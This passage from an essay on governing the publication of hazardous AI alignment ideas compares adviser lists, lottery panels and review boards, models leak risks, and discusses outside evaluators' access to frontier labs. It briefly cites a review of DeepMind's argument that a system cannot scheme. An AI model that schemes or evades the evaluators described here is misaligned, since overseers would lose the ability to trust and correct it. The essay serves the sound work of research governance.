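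Of the four bodies, this one comes closest to alignment research, since its panelists read AI proposals and asked about misuse. But the panel sees a plan before anyone knows the result, so it can ask for a safer dataset but can't weigh a surprising finding. The process works partly because everyone in it works for one university, which also controls the money. A funder of alignment research could impose the same condition on its own grantees, but an engineer at a frontier lab wouldn't have to meet it. The panelists could also work in the open more easily, because saying that a face-recognition system might misidentify some groups doesn't teach anyone to build a better one.

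### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government tried to decide for itself whether an article was too dangerous to publish. Howard Morland, a writer who opposed nuclear weapons, had written a piece for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. He had worked this out from public sources, including drawings in the *Encyclopedia Americana*, and from informal interviews with scientists. A draft reached the Department of Energy through a professor who disagreed with Morland's aims. The department asked the magazine not to publish, and when the editors refused, the government went to court.

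Its case rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment it exists, unless the government releases it. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret". It applied even to what Morland had worked out himself, though he had never held a security clearance or, as he maintained, seen a classified document.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren, in Wisconsin, stopped publication, first for a few days and then until a full trial. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would curtail its freedom to publish, while wrongly ruling against the government might help bring about a nuclear war. The same reasoning leads people to demand several votes, or everyone's, before they release an idea. It also gives a judge little reason ever to permit publication, because almost any loss looks small next to a nuclear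 war.

Secrecy strained the legal process. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances and read filings that its editors, the defendants, could not see.

The case then failed because the information was already public. Researchers working for the defence found declassified reports on weapons design on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear laboratory. Some of what the government called secret had appeared in a students' encyclopedia years earlier. In September a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that described much of the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ruled on whether "born secret" is constitutional.

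The lawsuit also drew attention to an article that might otherwise have had few readers. The government normally neither confirms nor denies what outsiders write about its weapons, so by suing it suggested that Morland was at least partly right. If people learned that a review panel had refused an AI paper, the refusal would likewise draw attention to the paper and suggest that it was at least partly right.

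The government's scientists had built hydrogen bombs, so they could tell whether Morland's design was correct. Nobody can judge a new training method that way without having tried it at scale, and any labs that have tried it have their own reasons for silence. American law also doesn't make an AI idea secret from the moment someone thinks of it, so a panel that objected to publication could not go to court on that ground.

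To use Morland's article, readers would have needed bomb-grade uranium or plutonium and a working atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb, and governments watch closely for people who try to get them. Repeating Fouchier's experiment takes a laboratory, live virus and training, though his critics worried that these requirements were shrinking. Someone who reads about the 20% saving can test it on a small model with a rented computer. Only a few companies can use it to train the most capable models, but they already own the computers, and their engineers are among the people most likely to read the paper.

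## Would a rotating panel or a review board do better?

No public body reviews alignment ideas for danger. People have sketched several designs for one, mostly in forum comments or a few paragraphs of longer papers, and other fields suggest more. None has a public record of handling AI ideas, so any comparison relies on argument, on what happened to similar bodies elsewhere, and on the invented figures used earlier for voting, queues and leaks.

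### Six designs

The simplest design is a public list of advisers. In the discussion of Kosoy's 2020 post, one participant suggested a web page that would link to articles and guidelines and name trusted people who had offered to give confidential feedback. An author would choose one of them and write to that person. The participant expected the page to be helpful, uncontroversial and feasible.

A hotline puts one person on duty instead of a panel or board. An Effective Altruism Forum post about deference in biosecurity proposed a trusted person whom newcomers could text at any time to ask whether something was an infohazard, or where they could safely discuss it. The proposal was for biosecurity, so applying it to AI is an inference.

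An alignment organisation could choose reviewers by lot, as courts choose jurors. It would keep a pool of perhaps 30 vetted people and draw three for each idea. This is an inference from juries, not a well-known proposal for AI ideas. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a lottery to stop labs from steering their claims away from scrutiny, but it selects which safety claims an outside team must check, not who judges them.

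A board with fixed terms replaces its members in stages. The US biosecurity board did this with overlapping terms of up to four years. There is no public record of anyone using such a board to judge AI ideas.

Some companies run their own boards, and Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* gives three examples with different powers. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's AETHER committee only advises the company's leaders. DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee oversees the company's human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind's committee comes closest to reviewing ideas, since AlphaFold was a research result.

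The last design is an independent board that serves many organisations. In *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a shared review board for the release of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The board would have developed norms for giving outside researchers access to models, data and code, but it would not have judged ideas.

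Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum came closer to the problem by asking whether individuals could privately consult any independent committee about AI. The questioner described two people who would need one. The first works at a large technology company and learns of a powerful algorithm without adequate safeguards, but can't publish it because it is a trade secret, and the police wouldn't treat it as a crime. The second has a promising idea that might be an infohazard. The questioner argued that a trusted group would help both of them even without legal authority. The question received no replies.

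### Navaie's committee

Navaie, who works at Lancaster University, gives the most detailed procedure for alignment research. It belongs to a code for documenting and checking safety research, which allows four levels of disclosure:

- Public release.
- Public release with sensitive parts removed.
- Access for vetted outsiders only.
- Delayed release, with an immediate announcement that something is being held back.

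Each decision to restrict a result goes to a committee that includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and one outside expert in the subject. Its members complete and sign a form with five parts: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm is, whether removing details would help, which level of disclosure applies, and when someone will reconsider the restriction. A missing part is a reason to reject the restriction. A public log records the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the members' names, but not the material itself. Anyone may challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a delay past the review date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must be new to it.

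Openness is the default here, so the committee judges whether secrecy is justified. It would restrain the people Millidge complains about, who call ideas dangerous without evidence, but not an overconfident author. The researcher with the 20% saving, for example, could publish without going before the committee.

The code also requires a more formal body, with standing members and recorded minutes, only for claims that people will use to justify releasing a system or setting policy. A training trick found by accident supports no such claim, so it would go to the lightest version of the committee, where the author has one of three seats. Navaie gives no voting rule.

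The public log also has a drawback. Navaie thinks that announcing a restriction and its basic rationale keeps the decision open to checking without defeating the restriction. That is plausible for a dataset of dangerous prompts but less so for a capability finding, because competitors who read that three named experts have locked away a training method learn that a method worth finding exists. To avoid this, the log would need very broad categories, and the broader they are, the less an outsider can check.

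Nobody has tested the committee. Navaie tested the code's scoring rubric, and two people who scored the same three papers agreed on 83% of the scores. But the rubric measures how well authors document their work. Navaie asks readers to treat the whole code as a proposal until someone runs a trial.

The closest existing thing to a review board is a review by METR (2025), the nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts of a report on risks from its models, and METR concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. So an outsider with the full text can judge what may be withheld, at least when the company wants the review and supplies the text.

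### The 20% saving before three judges

*A list of advisers.* The researcher picks a former lab engineer from a list of ten advisers and sends him two pages. If 1.8 ideas arrive each week, as in the earlier queue example, and researchers spread them evenly across the list, he gets about nine a year and can answer within days. He is the only other person who learns the idea. If he advises against publication, she can post it anyway or write to the next name on the list, and keep going until she reaches the most optimistic adviser.

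In a lottery panel, a clerk draws three names from a pool of 30 and tells each person the topic in one line so that they can declare conflicts. One works on training costs and withdraws, so the clerk draws a replacement. The panel members take a week to read the draft, write their verdicts separately and then decide by majority. The process might take two weeks. The three readers and the clerk learn the idea, and the person who withdrew learns that somebody may have a cheaper way to train models.

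If the panel refuses, the researcher can appeal once to three new people. In the model of independent errors, this raises the chance that a useful finding is published from 93% to over 99%, but also raises the chance for a harmful one from 7% to 13%. Seven people then know the idea instead of four. If each has a 95% chance of keeping it secret, the chance that it stays secret falls from 81% to 70%. A second appeal would increase both risks, so one is probably enough.

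An independent board has five members, who meet once a month, and two staff. Her draft waits two weeks on average for the next meeting. The members can't tell whether the saving would hold in large models, so they ask engineers at two competing labs only that question, without naming the component she changed. They decide a month later, about six weeks after she sent the draft. Seven people then know the idea, and the engineers know a little about it.

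If the board refuses, it gives the researcher written reasons, and she can answer them. She can also resubmit a version that explains what she learned about the component but leaves out the saving. She can even publish right away despite the refusal, unless a funder or employer requires her to obey the board.

The adviser is fast and discreet, but his verdict is one person's opinion. Of the three, only the board has a practical way to find out whether the idea works without showing it to a lab, and the process takes about six weeks.

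### Rotation spreads the power and the secret

A standing panel of three reads about 94 ideas a year in this example, and any two members can decide every case by agreeing. If a new panel is drawn at random from a pool of 30 for each idea, each person reads about nine a year. Any two people would sit on the same panel less than once a year on average, so a clique could control very few decisions. The random draw also prevents authors from choosing a friendly judge.

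But now 30 people know secrets. Suppose again that each person has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and that anyone who talks reveals everything they know.

| | Standing panel of three | Panels of three from a pool of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that nobody talks | 86% | 21% |
| Ideas one talker can reveal | 94 | about 9 |
| Average share of ideas that leak | 14% | 14% |

On average, rotating and standing panels leak the same amount. A standing panel carries a small risk that every idea leaks, while rotation makes it nearly certain that some will. Which is better depends on the ideas. If two findings are dangerous only in combination, a leak from the standing panel is worse, because one person knows both. An idea that could do enormous harm by itself is equally likely to leak from either panel.

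The equal averages also depend on the thirtieth person in the pool being as discreet as the third. An organisation that needs 30 people has to include colleagues it trusts less. If each person's chance of staying silent falls to 90%, the share of ideas that leak rises from 14% to 27%.

Fixed terms have a different problem, because new members who want to rule consistently have to know how their predecessors ruled. A board of five with two-year terms uses 25 people in ten years. If they all read the old files, an early idea eventually has 25 readers instead of five, and the chance that it stays secret falls from 77% to 28%. The board could keep a casebook with the methods removed, which would protect the secrets but make the precedents vaguer.

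A lottery also doesn't remove every concentration of power. Somebody has to keep the list of potential panelists, run the draw and see every submission, if only to notice when two panels have received the same idea. That person resembles Conjecture's infohazard coordinator, but has no vote.

### The designs compared

These figures assume 94 ideas a year, ten advisers on the list, a pool of 30 for the lottery, and boards of five that read everything. They leave out clerks and other staff. The judgments about conflicts, expertise and accountability are based on argument rather than measurement.

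| Design | Conflicts of interest | Concentration of power | Ideas per reviewer each year | Readers per idea, and chance it stays secret | Expertise | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of advisers | Author can pick an ally | Low, unless everyone writes to the same famous name | 9 if evenly spread | 1 (95%) | As good as the author's choice | None: no record and no duty to give reasons |
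| Hotline | One person's interests affect every answer | High | 94 short questions | 1 (95%), or better if the author stays vague | Broad but shallow | Little, unless someone keeps a log |
| Lottery panel | Draw can balance lab staff and outsiders | Low, except for whoever keeps the pool | 9 | 3 (86%) | Varies from panel to panel | Weak, since each panel dissolves |
| Board with fixed terms | Members can withdraw, but few can replace them | Moderate, and it ends with the term | 94 | 5 (77%), or 28% over ten years if successors read old files | Grows, then leaves with the member | Good, if members sign their decisions |
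| Board inside an institution | Members share the employer's interests | High, since the employer appoints | Only its own staff's ideas | 5 (77%), mostly colleagues who may know already | Strong on the institution's own work | To the employer, seldom to the public |
| Independent board | Depends on who pays | High, since one body serves the field | 94 | 5 (77%) | Strong only if labs share what they know | Best chance of public reports |

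An organisation can combine several of these arrangements. For example, an independent board could have fixed terms and use a lottery for appeals. For a busy field, the most useful combination may be a list of advisers for ordinary questions and a small board for the few ideas an adviser finds alarming. A board that had to read everything would face the same queue as a single reviewer, so it would need a month or more to reach a new draft.

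### What independence costs

An independent board needs funding from people it doesn't judge, access to secrets and enough reviewers. The arrangements frontier labs made with outside evaluators in autumn 2026 give some idea of how hard these are to get. Those evaluators examine companies, not individual papers, so the comparison only helps show what it takes to be independent.

In September 2026 six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators still lack uniform rules and have less power than the companies they assess. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

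A review board's independence would depend partly on who funds it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic has also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, but it pays Accenture directly and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. A review board for ideas would probably cost far less than auditing a lab, but philanthropic funders have views on which research matters, and labs have a stake in the verdicts.

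Even METR's embedded team can't see everything. It may publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove information in a few narrow categories, including details of its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, a French report, explains that the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other firms. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. The team also works apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see its work.

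This matters for the 20% saving because the researcher most needs to know whether labs already use her change, and a change to a model's component is an architectural detail. A board that served every lab would give each lab the same reason to refuse to share such details. The board could assign each company its own member, who would keep that company's information from the other members, but then no member could combine the answers, which is the point of having one board.

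Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish the results. Those at the middle level see more and don't need permission. METR was the only organisation at the top level in October 2026, so other outsiders who want both deep access and the freedom to publish have to earn a place there.

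Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* printed his comment beside those of other security vendors, who sell such services, but his point about staffing is sound. Reviewing an idea takes less work than auditing a company because the reviewer has only a few pages to read. But both jobs draw on the same small group of qualified people, and METR's six people now have a full-time task.

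Outside scrutiny can also deter people from submitting to it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) identifies important gaps in DeepMind's argument that one of its systems could not scheme, and raises the concern that publishing criticism might discourage labs from sharing such documents again. It is much easier for a researcher to avoid a harsh board by posting her idea without review than it is for a company to turn away auditors it has publicly promised to admit.

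### What could make a verdict binding

*A voluntary pledge* is the easiest to arrange. Kosoy meant her policy to be entirely voluntary, but she thought it could have "soft enforcement". Researchers who promised to follow it would earn some trust, and those with enough trust would get access to unpublished work and a part in decisions about it. This attracts researchers who want to know what the others know, but it gives no incentive to someone who already has all she needs for her paper. Conjecture tried to get other organisations to commit to similar rules. They were sympathetic, but none committed publicly.

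An employment contract has force because an employer can dismiss a person who breaks it. But it covers only employees and protects the employer's interests, which may include keeping outsiders away. OpenAI dismissed three people over confidential information in October 2026, and two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, an employee who sends a draft to an independent board without written permission is taking a risk, so any board that wants lab employees' ideas has to negotiate with the labs first.

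*A funder's condition* can reach independent researchers, who have no employer. An alignment funder could require grantees to show sensitive results to a board before they publish. This is an inference from Stanford's review of AI grants, and it would work less well for findings, because the researcher has usually spent the grant by the time a finding exists and would have only the next grant as a reason to comply. With a few large funders in the field, the condition would also give them a say over nearly everyone's research. Navaie suggests a gentler use of funders' power, setting aside 5 to 10% of their safety budgets for teams that try to refute prominent claims.

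*A conference's or forum's rule* applies to anyone who wants to present work there. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that labs submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it a legitimacy that a company's own publication lacks. It proposes that when material is too sensitive to release, a small trusted group examine it in confidence before the conference accepts the claim. The same group could in principle judge whether the work is too dangerous to publish. But a conference can withhold only its approval, and machine-learning authors often post a preprint before the conference decides, so a rejection would then come after the disclosure.

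A forum is better placed to review an idea before it becomes public, since a post there may be the first disclosure. Its moderators could hold a draft until a reviewer had read it. The planned alignment journal could set the same rule, although its editors intend to review only for immediate harms. Its advisory board, described in *an alignment journal coming soon*, includes a senior researcher at DeepMind and the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, so the board would need a recusal policy before judging capability findings.

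*Law* is the only one of these that could bind everybody in a country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a hypothetical international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 possible measures, including official review of research plans and of papers before publication. The paper leaves open which research the agreement would forbid, and a reviewer of ideas has to answer that question. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls that figure speculative.

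Scher also cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models with fewer than eight high-end chips or their equivalent. Officials have no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. They could easily find a forbidden paper once it was public, but by then everyone else could read it too. A law would therefore work mainly by deterring authors who want their names on their work, and it would not stop someone who posts anonymously.

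### Authors who publish elsewhere

In the discussion of Kosoy's post, a commenter who had so far made ad hoc decisions about his own posts preferred "guidance, options, and resources" to a "policy". He wrote that moderators could enforce a policy on their site, but authors who disagreed with it would just publish elsewhere. The same objection applies to every design without the force of law.

It is true, and it matters less than it seems to. Suppose authors submit only ideas that they themselves want to publish, and a panel of three decides by majority. With the independent errors used earlier, a harmful finding gets out as follows:

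| What refused authors do | Harmful finding (value −1) gets out | Useful finding (value +1) gets out |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | 0.01 | 0.78 |
| Half publish anyway | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| All publish anyway | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The last row is the same as having no panel. If half the refused authors ignore the verdict, the panel still cuts harmful releases by about half and blocks few useful findings. An advisory panel can therefore be worth having even if it cannot punish anyone.

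The model leaves out three things. First, authors may become careless because they expect the panel to catch their mistakes. If they submit everything and follow the verdict without judging for themselves, the chance of a harmful release rises from 0.01 to 0.07. Second, a refusal can attract attention to an idea, as the government's lawsuit did for the hydrogen bomb article. Third, the authors who defy a panel are likely to be the most confident, or to think that AI poses little danger, rather than a random half. Most researchers who think AI poses little danger will never submit anything.

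Authors are more likely to obey a refusal, and less likely to leave, if they get a quick answer and a specific reason. It also helps if they know when the refusal will end, which is why Navaie's form asks for a review date. Computer-security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and the deadline reassures them that the company can't bury their work. Nobody can prepare the world for a cheaper training method in 90 days, so a deadline would only delay publication of the 20% saving. But an author may accept a year's wait where she would have rejected a permanent ban.

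Secrecy can also be made more attractive to authors. *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* argues that existing policies concentrate on containing information, when researchers also need a way to share it safely. If a blocked paper still reaches twenty colleagues who can use it, credit its author and cite it later, she loses much less than if she couldn't share it at all.

### Who chooses the judges

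Even with a lottery, someone has to choose the names in the pool. Suppose that ten of the 30 people in it work at frontier labs. About a quarter of all possible three-person panels would have a majority of lab employees. If the rules instead required one name from the lab staff and two from the others, no panel would have a lab majority. So the people who choose the pool and its categories have more influence than the draw does.

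Kosoy and one of her critics disagreed about who those people should be. The critic thought that guidelines need to involve everyone they affect, and that pushing rules on researchers from outside is unhelpful or even harmful because it makes them defensive about their work. The critic also thought it would be unwise for AI safety researchers to agree among themselves, half in public, on what to withhold from everyone else when the wider machine-learning community does much of the work under discussion. The critic wanted individuals to keep making decisions while a much broader discussion took place about how the world should handle unsafe machine learning, and pointed out that nuclear, chemical and biological research had produced a large literature on such problems.

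Kosoy answered that she might have been unclear. She wanted guidelines for her own research and for other alignment researchers who might be interested, so nobody would be imposing anything from outside. The wider AI community did not share her assumptions about risk, and she believed most of its work was actively harmful. She therefore did not expect it to accept her guidelines and was mostly uninterested in its advice. She wanted to withhold things from that community more than from the general public. Writing rules that it would also accept was a different challenge, for other people to take on. She found the literature potentially valuable, but from a quick look she thought it stopped short of concrete procedures.

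Each position is reasonable for a different kind of rule. When a few researchers pledge to consult one another about their own findings, they can choose whatever judges they trust. They gain nothing by giving seats to people who expect no danger and could use the findings at work. But a conference rule, a funder's condition or a law would also apply to people who reject Kosoy's assumptions, and the critic is right that they would resist judges they had no part in choosing. The government's biologists could appeal to a danger that nearly everyone recognised, since H5N1 had already killed people, but alignment researchers who want to bind others would first have to persuade them that the danger is real.

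Judges chosen only from people who agree would also share many errors, including some that an ordinary machine-learning engineer could quickly correct.

Outsiders could do some of the work without learning any secrets. They could help decide how much evidence a refusal needs, how long it should last, when a reviewer must withdraw and whether an author can appeal. They could also nominate some candidates for the pool, who would be vetted like everyone else. The criteria for danger are harder to share, because Kosoy thought that a list of what powerful AI still lacks might itself be hazardous. A board could publish its full procedure and show that list only to its members, but authors would then be judged by a standard they had not seen.
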